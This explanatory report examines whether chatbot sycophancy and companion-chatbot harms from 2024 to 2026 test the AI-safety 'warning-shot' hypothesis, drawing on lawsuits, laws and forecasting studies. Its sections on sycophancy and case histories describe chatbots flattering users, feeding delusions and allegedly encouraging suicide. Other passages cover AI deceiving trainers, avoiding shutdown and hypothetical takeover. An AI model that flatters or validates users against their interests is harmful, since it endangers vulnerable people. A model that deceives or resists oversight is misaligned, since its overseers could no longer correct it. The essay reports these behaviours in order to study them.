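# Sycophancy and companion-chatbot harms as tests of the warning-shot hypothesis

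## What the warning-shot hypothesis claims and how chatbot harms can test it

In writing about AI safety, a warning shot is a harmful or alarming event involving AI, short of catastrophe, that could prompt people to act against worse ones. The warning-shot hypothesis is the claim that such events will happen early enough, and will lead people to prevent larger AI failures effectively. Some policy positions depend on this hypothesis without naming it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, once wrote that much more significant action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today" (quoted in the forum essay *Preparing for a warning shot*). Anyone who takes that position is counting on the evidence to arrive before the damage is beyond repair, and on people to act on that evidence.

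For years, people argued about the hypothesis using thought experiments and comparisons with nuclear accidents and pandemics. The first large real-world test came between 2024 and 2026, when chatbots with hundreds of millions of users flattered people, sometimes fed their delusions, and were involved in a number of suicides. Journalists, companies, courts and legislatures all reacted. The result of the test depends on how far the reaction went and whether the harms caused it.

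### Broad and strict senses of the term

The explainer site AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* traces the term's use in AI safety to a 2019 article by the researcher Paul Christiano. It notes that some people apply the term to any AI-caused event that inspires concern, while others reserve it for events with disastrous consequences such as mass death. If an AI system tried to break out of its safeguards and engineers caught it before it did any harm, only the first group would call that a warning shot. The EA Forum's *Warning shot* uses a narrow definition, a global catastrophe that indirectly lowers existential risk (the risk of human extinction or some equally permanent disaster) by making people worry about the next one. It uses "warning sign" for anything milder, including a persuasive book.

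A warning shot can also be defined by how many people's minds it changes, whatever the size of the harm. In a March 2020 question on the forum LessWrong, *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, Daniel Kokotajlo defined it as an event that changes the minds of more than half of the relevant people who are sceptical or dismissive of existential risk from AI at the time. One commenter objected that COVID-19 would probably fail that standard for pandemics, and that perhaps no existential risk would ever meet it again. Kokotajlo conceded that a run of minor events that gradually won over most sceptics would do just as well, and was much more likely. In later forum exchanges, people called an AI's failed attempt to take over the world a "strong" warning shot and lesser harms "weak" ones. They disagreed largely about whether weak ones would make institutions much more careful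 or only slightly more careful.

The strict bar may be very high. Another LessWrong post, *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, cites a study in which sceptics said they would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.10% to 0.25% after an escalating series of disasters that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage.

Strict definitions of this sort also have a logical drawback. If an event counts as a warning shot only once it has changed minds, then every warning shot changes minds by definition. Testing the hypothesis requires a definition that leaves the outcome open. A warning shot can instead be defined as an event that could prompt action against worse ones, whether or not anyone acts. The chatbot harms meet this definition, but whether they changed minds about catastrophic risk still has to be tested.

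### From a harm to the prevention of a larger one

The hypothesis is easier to examine as a chain of seven links:

1. An AI system does harm.
2. People beyond those directly affected notice.
3. They attribute the harm to AI, and not only to the victim's illness, family or circumstances.
4. The attribution raises public or official concern.
5. Companies change what they build or how they release it.
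6. Legislators, regulators or courts change the rules.
7. People take precautions against different and larger failures, and not only against a repeat of this one.

If each step had an 80% chance of happening, given the ones before it, the whole sequence would happen about 20% of the time. Real events don't always follow the listed order, which helps in some ways. A company may correct a product before the public has heard of the problem, and the public may first hear of it through a lawsuit. Noticing the harm is less likely than it looks. The University of Southern Queensland (UniSQ, 2025) pointed out that nobody was monitoring the harms of companion chatbots, so what was known about them came largely from families, reporters and lawyers.

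Precaution against different and larger failures is the most important link for catastrophic risk and the hardest to establish. Engineers can make a chatbot less flattering without learning anything about how to handle an AI system that hides its aims. According to the reply to Kokotajlo, if developers eliminate the obvious failures one by one and only those of patient, treacherous systems remain, everything depends on "how much people are willing to generalize".

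People sometimes respond to a harm with rules that cover much more than the original case, but the size of the harm is a poor guide to how broad the response will be. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue of past cases, describes how two scandals in American medical research, the Willowbrook hepatitis study and the Tuskegee syphilis study, contributed to a 1974 law and then to review boards for all research on human subjects at federally funded institutions. By contrast, the suspicion that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory led to some efforts to ban risky virus research but no significant change of policy, although the pandemic had killed millions.

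### Chatbots, companions and flattery

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, mostly turned its users' statements back into questions, yet many users felt a connection with it. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, wrote in 1976, as quoted by McGill University, that very short exposure to a simple program could "induce powerful delusional thinking". Today's chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on large language models, which have learned from vast amounts of text to compose new replies to almost any message.

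A companion chatbot is one designed or used for a continuing, human-like relationship. Character.AI, a service built for this purpose, offers tens of thousands of chatbots that mimic particular personas. It had more than 20 million monthly users in 2025, according to UniSQ. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) cites research in which 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?* adds that 52% used one regularly. The category's boundaries are unclear because many people confide in general-purpose assistants not marketed as friends, and legal definitions differ on whether they cover such use.

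Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter, agree with or validate a user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. It plausibly comes from the way companies train chatbots, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. Developers first train a base model on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, the developers' system scores them, and training makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. Some of these scores, called reward signals, reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others reflect whether users like it.

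People often like agreement, which is where the problem of sycophancy starts. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites research in which convincingly written sycophantic answers were preferred to correct ones in a non-negligible fraction of comparisons. Sycophancy also varies a good deal by subject. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 measurement by Anthropic of conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

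### Why the test is fair, and why it is only partial

Warning-shot theorists mostly worried about AI systems that behave in ways their developers did not intend. Sycophancy fits that description fairly well. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, includes the instruction "don't be sycophantic". In April 2025 the company nevertheless released an update to its GPT-4o model that, by its own account, validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions in ways it had not intended.

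Plaintiffs instead blame a commercial decision to keep users engaged. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, allege in their complaint that the chatbot was "functioning exactly as designed" when it validated their son's most self-destructive thoughts. For the April update, OpenAI's explanation is stronger, since the company withdrew the model within days. For products that sell attachment, the plaintiffs' explanation is stronger. Which explanation is right affects whether the harms are a warning about training methods that developers do not fully control or about companies that can control a behaviour and profit from leaving it alone.

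According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time of the faulty update. The alleged victims were identifiable, and their families could sue. First Things' *The Twisted Consequences of Chatbots* reports that plaintiffs filed seven suits against OpenAI in one day in November 2025, four over suicides and three over mental health crises. The range of alleged harms has since widened. AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that a coalition of prosecutors wrote to AI companies after a mass shooting in Canada and suicides in Florida and Texas in which chatbot conversations allegedly played some part.

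Some people who fear much larger disasters have presented these cases as warnings in the hypothesis's sense. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in Health Tech World's *Chatbot-linked deaths highlight existential AI risks, says expert* (2025) that Raine's death shows how hard AI systems are to control. An online supplement to the book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the argument at length about chatbot-associated delusions. These delusions, which the press often calls "AI psychosis", appear or worsen during long chatbot use, whether or not the chatbot caused them. The supplement's argument rests less on the damage than on the fact that developers were trying to stop the behaviour and for months could not.

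The same supplement concedes that the analogy's main limit is that chatbots do not appear to be strategic about causing delusions. None has, for example, persuaded a wealthy user to pay vulnerable people to chat more. No AI in these cases resisted correction or concealed a plan, and OpenAI was able to put the old model back. A related limit is that more skilful flattery might have passed without comment. Harlan Stewart, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in a post quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* that people were talking about GPT-4o because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant".

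The failure was conspicuous, the developer could reverse it, and many of the victims were young, so these harms should have been relatively easy to respond to. If people still failed to respond, there would be little reason to expect better when a failure is hidden and its victims are harder to identify. A strong response would be only modest evidence about those harder cases. But the harms were private tragedies scattered over many months, and governments might respond more strongly to a single spectacular event.

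### What would count as evidence

Many laws, lawsuits and company announcements followed the chatbot harms. Timing is the natural first check on whether the harms caused them. A change that came before the incidents cannot be their effect, and one that came within days, like the withdrawal of the GPT-4o update, very probably is. If a change came a year or more later, its timing is little help in deciding whether the harms caused it.

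The reasons lawmakers give for a law are useful evidence, but they should be partly discounted. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that California's chatbot law of September 2026 bears Adam Raine's name. Its sponsors plainly had his case in mind, but politicians also attach sympathetic names to measures they already wanted. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law the following month, ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) noted both the growing warnings about existential risk and her reelection campaign.

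Regulation that follows a warning shot may also have causes that were already at work. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 is a standard example of a warning shot, yet AI Impacts records that American safety rules were tightening before it and that utilities had already cancelled many planned plants. For chatbots, the obvious rival explanation is earlier experience with social media. *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026) urges regulators to apply the lessons of social media's failure. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) is less favorable to the nearly 100 state chatbot bills introduced by August 2026, which it sees as part of the reflex to "protect the children" that greets every new technology. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) finds that many of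 the claims in eight states' October lawsuits resemble those that Meta had recently settled.

The content of a measure can help separate these causes. A time limit for minors could have come from a social media bill, but New York's ban on chatbots that flatter children or claim to have emotions looks much more like a response to chatbots.

Responses can also be judged by their depth, which has three levels. The shallowest changes alter one product, as when OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o. Deeper changes alter how a company approves its products. OpenAI promised such a change in May 2025, when it said it would stop a release if the model failed an evaluation of its behaviour. The deepest changes alter what companies are allowed to do. New York's law is one example, since a violation can lead to damages, destruction of data or the shutdown of the chatbot. However, a law with wide exemptions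 may achieve less than a strict internal test, and McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products.

Finally, a response to a warning shot may not last. Japan shut down all its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011, but later restarted some. Company promises can lapse quietly, particularly where outsiders cannot check them. Three months after the GPT-4o episode, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had neither published technical details of its fixes nor arranged independent verification. A federal statute can pre-empt, or override, state laws on the same subject. Public alarm can fade as similar events become familiar. Much of the legislation is too recent to judge, and New York's law does not take effect until January 1, 2027.

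### Timeline

Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, give the date and number of the California statute; the other entries draw on works already introduced.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Adam Raine dies by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT | Health Tech World |
| April 25, 2025 | OpenAI completes the release of a sycophantic GPT-4o update, which it begins to withdraw three days later | OpenAI |
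| May 2, 2025 | OpenAI publishes a detailed account of what went wrong | OpenAI |
| May 2025 | *Rolling Stone* reports on chatbot-associated delusions | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |
| September 29, 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights |
| November 2025 | Plaintiffs file seven suits against OpenAI on one day | First Things |
| September 10, 2026 | California enacts SB 1119, "Adam's Law" | Eichen and Leong |
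| October 14, 2026 | Eight state attorneys general sue OpenAI | Bernard and Hendrix |
| October 28, 2026 | New York bans "unsafe" companion features for minors | ABC News |
| December 3, 2026 | Prosecutors urge AI companies to add safeguards against gun violence | AsiaOne |

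## Why people expect small AI failures to prompt action, or not to

The chatbot harms can test the warning-shot hypothesis only if its supporters and critics disagreed about what such harms would lead to. Few people on either side wrote about flattering chatbots in advance. Most were thinking of escaped models, engineered viruses or attacks on power grids, so their predictions for chatbots have to be inferred from their reasoning.

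### Learning from release

OpenAI has long made a hopeful case for iterative deployment, which means releasing AI systems in steps so that developers and society can learn from real use. Testers cannot foresee everything that hundreds of millions of people will do with a chatbot, so some failures will appear only after release. If each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, those failures should be small enough to correct. Gradual release also gives the public and legislators time to get used to the technology and to write rules while the stakes are fairly low. If a company instead worked in private until it released a very powerful system, people might get their first experience of AI and their first serious accident at about the same time.

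For iterative deployment to work, the developer has to notice the harm and understand it well enough that the correction carries over to later models, all before releasing something more dangerous. This implies fairly definite predictions about sycophancy. OpenAI should have caught the flattery soon after release, corrected it, and changed its tests so that the next model did not repeat the mistake. It should also have been better prepared for the next unwanted behaviour. The users exposed to these failures did not agree to be part of an experiment, and some of them are children, so the case for learning this way also depends on the harms staying small.

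Early theorists of AI risk, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, mostly expected no useful warning, because a system capable of taking control would also be capable of behaving well until it could succeed. AI has since developed in ways that weaken this expectation. Companies retrain and replace their models often, so a model with aims of its own could not be sure its successor would share them, and might act early and clumsily. Models are also very good at some tasks and poor at others, so one might misjudge its abilities and fail visibly. This case for expecting warnings is weaker if progress is fast, because fewer partial failures would then occur before models became dangerous.

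Once failures are visible, people who want regulation can ask legislators to respond to something that has happened instead of a forecast. Kokotajlo similarly describes many minor events gradually persuading most sceptics. If this reasoning is right, people who heard about the chatbot cases should have started to worry about AI systems that developers cannot fully control, as well as about chatbots.

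### What research on disasters adds

Political scientists have studied how shocks change policy for decades, mostly without AI in mind. John Kingdon described policymaking as three separate streams: the problems officials notice, the proposals specialists have drafted, and the political mood. When the streams meet, a policy window opens, and someone with a proposal ready may get it enacted before the window closes. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare describe focusing events in this scheme as events that reveal problems. They also cover Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's theory of why policy stays the same for years and then changes abruptly. In that theory, attention to an issue rises, much of it negative, and people come to see the existing policy differently. A focusing event sometimes draws that attention.

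In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied aviation security, the September 11 attacks, earthquakes and hurricanes to find out when a catastrophe leads to new policy. He considered conditions such as media attention, an issue that matters to much of the public, existing advocacy groups, and policy ideas worked out beforehand. He also distinguished between new laws, shifts in political alliances, and changes in how people understand the problem. A law on companion chatbots would be the first kind of change, and a widespread belief that developers do not control their models would be the last.

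A legislature can act after a disaster because voters want it to do something, and still draw the wrong lesson or none. *Review of Lessons of Disaster* (Reiners, 2007) explains that Birkland separates policy learning from simple policy change. His earlier book asked how far disasters influence the policy agenda, and *Lessons of Disaster* asks whether they lead to learning. The amount of learning varied across the four areas he studied, so a focusing event does not reliably produce it. For the chatbot harms, a better measure of success than the number of new statutes is therefore whether legislators and companies did something they would not have known to do before.

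According to a course paper on MIT OpenCourseWare, highly visible, concentrated and symbolic events mobilise people more easily than events whose effects are diffuse, probabilistic and caused by complicated technical failures. Oil spills drive policy in this way, whereas Three Mile Island had no real effect on policy, even though it became a rallying cry for a strong anti-nuclear movement.

This research suggests that chatbot harms will prompt a strong response to individual cases and a weak one to the training method that may have contributed to them. A teenager's death is concentrated and symbolic, and the victim has a name and grieving parents. The training method is technical, and its effects are spread over millions of private conversations. Most of the research also concerns sudden events such as earthquakes, so for chatbots a lawsuit or newspaper investigation may have to serve as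 the sudden event.

### Why a failure may alarm nobody

In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern objects that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". The same event can be a warning to one person and a minor bug to another. Gwern's example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Mikhail Parakhin, who led the Bing team, treated the threats as a bug that engineers could easily patch. Other people found them funny, and some set Sydney's outbursts to music.

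Gwern argues that weak AI systems will usually fail in ways that look amateurish, and that people will laugh at them as they would at a small child who threatens to kill somebody. Adults can safely laugh at the child because children nearly always grow up into moral adults, but nobody has comparable grounds for confidence about AI. Near misses can also reassure people, because when nothing terrible follows, those with a reason to carry on conclude that the danger was exaggerated. This continues until a real accident, after which investigators find a long list of ignored warnings.

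Gwern reserves the term "warning shot" for events in which nothing bad happens, so would not apply it to a death. The argument concerns comic failures and therefore applies less fully to cases like Adam Raine's death. But a company can treat a grave harm, like a comic one, as a fault to patch. If Gwern is right, companies would have patched each chatbot failure without fixing anything fundamental, and the public would have been a little less surprised each time.

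Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that counting on a disaster to prompt action is callous and misjudges how people react. In a hypothetical case, an AI system that runs intensive-care machines kills several thousand patients because it calculates that their deaths would reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the true cause, much of the public has settled on a different explanation or lost interest, and some commentators are debating whether the patients should have been kept alive. The next such event worries people less because they have heard of one before.

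Elmore thinks a warning works when people already know that such evidence would show AI to be dangerous, can recognise it quickly, and can see something to do in response. ChatGPT was such a warning for Elmore, who had firm views about what computers could do with language and left another field to start PauseAI US within months. Warnings can also fail with specialists. Elmore says people in AI safety used to agree that an AI caught deceiving its trainers would be a reason to stop, but when an Anthropic experiment produced something similar, they argued about whether it counted.

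It was easier to establish what happened in the chatbot cases than in the hospital scenario, because families could show the written conversations. But the conversations did not make the cases easier to interpret. Few people had learned beforehand to see a flattering chatbot as evidence of weak control over AI, so Elmore's reasoning suggests that most would have taken the cases as a story about vulnerable teenagers or irresponsible companies.

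### Patched behaviour and fading alarm

In a September 2025 interview with the Guardian, Nate Soares called the effect of chatbots on mental health a warning about superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people (Milmo, 2025, *Warning over mental health impact of AI chatbots*). He saw Adam Raine's death as a sign of how hard AI is to control.

The online supplement to his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is much less hopeful that companies will learn from such a warning. Its section *Will there be warning shots?* compares AI companies with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed the crew. NASA's engineers understood every component of the spacecraft. They traced the fire's probable cause to a silver-plated wire with worn insulation near a leaky coolant line, and found that the pure oxygen in the cabin had made the fire worse. Six of the seven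 missions that later tried to land on the Moon succeeded. He and Yudkowsky argue that an AI company cannot investigate an unwanted behaviour this way, because nobody can trace the behaviour to its origin inside the model. Instead, the company retrains the model until the behaviour is rare. Their example is sycophancy, which companies had still not eliminated by August 2025.

The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, which published an account of how its training had produced the faulty GPT-4o update. But that account is about the scores used in training. A company that knows which change made a model worse, but not what the model learned from it, cannot be confident about the next change.

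Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a disaster would draw people's attention to the right danger. In their view, a system able to defeat humanity would not make clumsy mistakes first, so any disaster that people survive will come from a weaker system, and the remedies it prompts will be suited to weaker systems. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might respond that they must quickly build better defensive AI. After harm from a chatbot, they might similarly claim that a more capable model would be better at recognising a user in distress. That claim might well be true, which would make it a more persuasive argument for continuing development.

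Alarm may also fade because somebody raised it too early. *The Lemoine Effect*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. The most easily alarmed person speaks up first, and others correctly dismiss the claim because the technology does not yet justify it. The subject is then difficult to raise again, even when the technology has changed. Science fiction had treated a machine's claim to have feelings as momentous. When chatbots started to make such claims, Yudkowsky and Soares write, companies trained them to stop and did nothing about the underlying question.

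This explanation fits claims of AI sentience better than it fits chatbot-associated delusions. Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient was probably false, whereas the first reports of deluded users described people who were already in serious trouble. Habituation, in which alarm fades as similar events become familiar, fits the delusions better because it can happen even when the first alarm was justified. Under either explanation, we would expect later deaths to get less coverage and a weaker official response than equally serious earlier ones. A year after the Guardian interview, *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026) still urged readers to heed the warning signs.

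### Eight conditions for an effective warning

In 2026, advocates of halting frontier AI development turned doubts like these into a list of criteria. They argued that a warning shot needs to satisfy all eight to motivate an effective response:

1. Likely: the event is plausible, given what people understand now.
2. Timely: it happens while effective prevention is still possible.
3. Visceral: it makes a strong impression on people.
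4. Sudden: the harm arrives quickly enough for society to experience a shared moment, and people do not get used to it by degrees.
5. Unexpected: it is well outside what the audience thought plausible, so that they cannot write it off as bad luck.
6. Attribution: people believe that AI caused it. Whether AI really did is less important.
7. Backlash: it makes people hostile to further AI development, and not keener on it.
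8. Response availability: a well-formed and legitimate policy is ready, and its advocates are in a position to promote it.

The advocates applied the first seven factors to AI-assisted pandemics, several military uses of AI, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but not to chatbot harms. They left out the eighth because it depends little on the event itself. An engineered virus would be sudden and visceral, but investigators might never establish that AI had helped to design it, and governments would want more medical AI to fight it. An impressive military system would make most governments want their own. People have heard about cyberattacks for so long that a slightly worse one each year might never shock them. The advocates concluded that, quite plausibly, no warning shot would produce an adequate response.

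Backlash is the most debatable item on the list, because it belongs there only if the right response is to restrain AI development as a whole. Somebody who mainly wants safer products could be satisfied with strict testing rules that nobody resented. The method also grades each kind of event separately, though a series of events might succeed together where each would fail alone. The advocates allow for this when they say good governance may come through many imperfect steps.

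### What sceptics said would change their minds

Most of these arguments rest on guesses about how doubters would react. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked doubters directly. In April and May 2023, they brought together 11 people who were sceptical of existential risk from AI and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. The participants debated for eight weeks the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and their median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%.

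Argument had hardly changed the sceptics' views. The researchers also asked what each person would believe if certain events happened by 2030. Some of these forecasts took about ten minutes, and others took about an hour.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event, median sceptic | Chance of the event, median concerned participant | Sceptics' median estimate of catastrophe if it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
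| "Warning shot" (quick) | 3% | 17% | 0.25% |
| "Escalating warning shots" (quick) | 0.2% | 9% | 0.32% |
| "Escalating warning shots" (longer) | 0.25% | 5% | 1.3% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown (quick) | 1% | 40% | 0.25% |
| The same finding (longer) | 1% | 25% | 1% |

The escalating warning shots were two separate events in which AI systems killed large numbers of people, with more deaths in the second. The 0.25% estimate is for the question labelled "Warning shot", and the escalating version moved the sceptics further. The answers are rough, since the same finding by evaluators led to an estimate of 0.25% after ten minutes' thought and 1% after an hour's. With 11 people in a group, one or two people changing their minds could shift the median considerably.

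A tenfold rise from 0.1% to 1% still leaves a sceptic's estimate far below the concerned group's. Sceptics who would need to see mass deaths before their estimate reached about 1% would presumably not raise it much because of a number of suicides in which a chatbot's role was disputed. But people can support the same policy without agreeing on the probability. One participant in the sceptical group thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance.

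The sceptics' low estimates depended partly on the warning-shot hypothesis. They tended to argue that society would respond well if AI systems showed early signs of harming people. A weak response to the chatbot harms would therefore be evidence against part of their case, even if the harms themselves were too small to worry them.

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project. Three of the six said they did so because policymakers and ordinary people had been paying more attention to the dangers of AI since GPT-4 came out. For both groups, the most informative development by 2030 would be people like themselves changing their minds. An event may therefore persuade people mainly through colleagues they already trust.

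The participants made these forecasts before the chatbot deaths were widely known and before more than three years of rapid progress in AI. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), came out much later but concerns the same project.

### The case for preparation

Many of those who expect small failures to prompt action, and many who doubt it, agree that an event does little by itself. Birkland looked for advocacy groups and ready-made ideas, Elmore wants a public that already understands the risk, and the eighth criterion is a policy that has supporters. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of the American overthrow of Iraq's government after the September 11 attacks. That government had little to do with the attacks, but some American officials already wanted to remove it, and the attacks gave them an excuse. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest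 that officials who were ready could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence.

The example should worry them as much as it encourages them, because if prepared people can attach an event to almost any policy, so can those who want to build AI faster. Preparation also tempts people to exaggerate. Researchers who believe the danger is very great have a motive to present ambiguous results as alarming, and every exaggeration that others expose makes the next warning easier to ignore.

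People who emphasise preparation differ over what it involves. Elmore thinks it is the ordinary work of persuading the public, which campaigners should be doing whether or not a disaster is coming. Others think that policy windows open suddenly, so they would keep draft proposals in reserve, avoid dramatic statements that damage their credibility now, and get to know officials before they need anything from them.

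The emphasis on preparation implies that the response to chatbot harms would depend on who was ready in 2025. Child-safety campaigners and legislators had years of experience with social media, and lawyers could use product-liability law. People worried about superintelligence also had proposals, but it was much harder to explain how these related to a teenager's conversations with a chatbot.

### Rival predictions for the chatbot harms

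Some outcomes fit more than one view. A narrow law on companion chatbots, for example, could reflect shallow alarm or an old proposal that became timely. The views differ most clearly on whether people would take precautions against other kinds of AI failure.

| Stage | If small failures teach people | If alarm leads nowhere | If preparation decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | People see a failure to control how AI behaves | People blame illness, family or one careless company | People accept the explanation that organised groups offer them |
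| Public concern | Worry spreads from chatbots to AI in general, and lasts | Worry peaks early, and later cases of equal gravity get less attention | Worry lasts where campaigners keep the subject in the news |
| Company practice | Companies correct the fault quickly, test for it before release, and rarely repeat it | The behaviour becomes rarer but returns in other forms, and release decisions hardly change | Companies change as much as organised outside pressure requires |
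| Courts and legislation | New rules govern how companies test and release AI | New rules cover a few chatbot features, or never take effect | New rules closely resemble proposals that existed before the harms |
| Larger AI failures | Companies and governments take precautions against different and more dangerous failures | Nobody takes precautions beyond chatbots | Precautions appear only where advocates had already made the connection |

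## What harms were reported and how far chatbots caused them

Attribution, the third link in the chain, requires people to judge that a chatbot contributed to a harm, and the later links depend on that judgment. In many of these cases the messages survive, so it is fairly clear what the chatbot wrote but much less clear what would have happened to the same person without it. Most of the detailed accounts come from legal complaints, which lawyers write to win, and much of what they contain is still allegation.

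### Deaths and delusions in 2024 and 2025

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to personas on Character.AI, mainly one modelled on a television character, and he exchanged messages with it shortly before his death. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that the service drew him into a romantic and sexual relationship and responded dangerously when he mentioned suicide.

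Adam Raine was 16 when he died in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. His parents allege that it discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI replied in court that he had been having suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. Both descriptions of the conversations could be accurate.

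The seven suits of November 2025 also concern ChatGPT. Four are about people who died by suicide: Amaurie Lacey, 17, Zane Shamblin, 23, Joshua Enneking, 26, and Joe Ceccanti, 48. Jacob Irwin, Hannah Madden and Allan Brooks brought the other three, and say that the chatbot drew them into delusions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) lists dependency and addiction among the other allegations.

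Brooks, a recruiter from Ontario with no known history of mental illness, is the best documented of the survivors. Over about three weeks in May 2025, he came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He asked ChatGPT dozens of times whether this was real, and it kept assuring him that it was. He gave up the belief after Google's Gemini chatbot told him the discovery was very unlikely to be real. He later let reporters read his whole conversation with ChatGPT. The case is good evidence that a chatbot can help build up a false belief in someone who was apparently well. It doesn't allow a fair comparison of the two chatbots, because Gemini received the claims in a new conversation, while ChatGPT was continuing one full of its own encouragement.

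Other people in the press reports of spring 2025 were already ill. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) summarises the case of a 35-year-old man diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. He became fixated on an AI entity called Juliet, decided that OpenAI executives had killed it, and threatened to kill them. Police killed him after he attacked them with a knife. The same reports include a 29-year-old mother of two who believed that ChatGPT allowed communication between dimensions.

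### The cases of 2026 and violence towards others

The deadliest case is the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The 18-year-old suspect allegedly killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then six people at a secondary school, five of them children. She also died. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports survivors' allegations that, about eight months before the shooting, OpenAI's automated system flagged her ChatGPT account for planning an attack, an internal safety team recommended telling the police, and company leaders overruled the team and closed the account. She then opened another. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for the failure to report the account. The suits also claim that the company's head of global affairs took part in the decision, which the company denies.

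These allegations differ from those in the suicide cases. Raine's parents blame the chatbot's replies for their son's state of mind, whereas the Tumbler Ridge survivors mainly blame people at OpenAI who had a warning and did not share it. A lawyer for the survivors also says the chatbot helped plan the murders, but outsiders have had little chance to check this. British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the province the suspect's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

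A survivor of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University also claims, in a lawsuit against OpenAI, that ChatGPT helped the attacker plan it (Sutton 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). In one of the suits over that shooting, OpenAI responded that it could not have known what the attacker intended and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Plaintiffs in other cases have blamed chatbots for murder-suicides.

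Plaintiffs also kept filing suits over suicide and delusion through 2026. Cole (2026) writes in *Tell Everyone* about Austin Gordon, who died at 40 after allegedly becoming emotionally reliant on ChatGPT. In June a Canadian mother alleged that the chatbot had encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). In October the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. A man who already had bipolar disorder says that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*).

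Even if every allegation is true, these cases are a poor sample of how chatbots affect people. Lawyers prefer cases with a complete record and a sympathetic victim, and people whom a chatbot persuaded to call a helpline have no reason to sue.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

The widest view of the problem comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company wrote guides describing worrying conversations, asked outside clinicians to review its definitions, and estimated how often such conversations occurred in real use. It published only percentages, but Raicu pointed out in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that Altman had recently said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so the percentages can be converted into numbers of people.

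| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Out of 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
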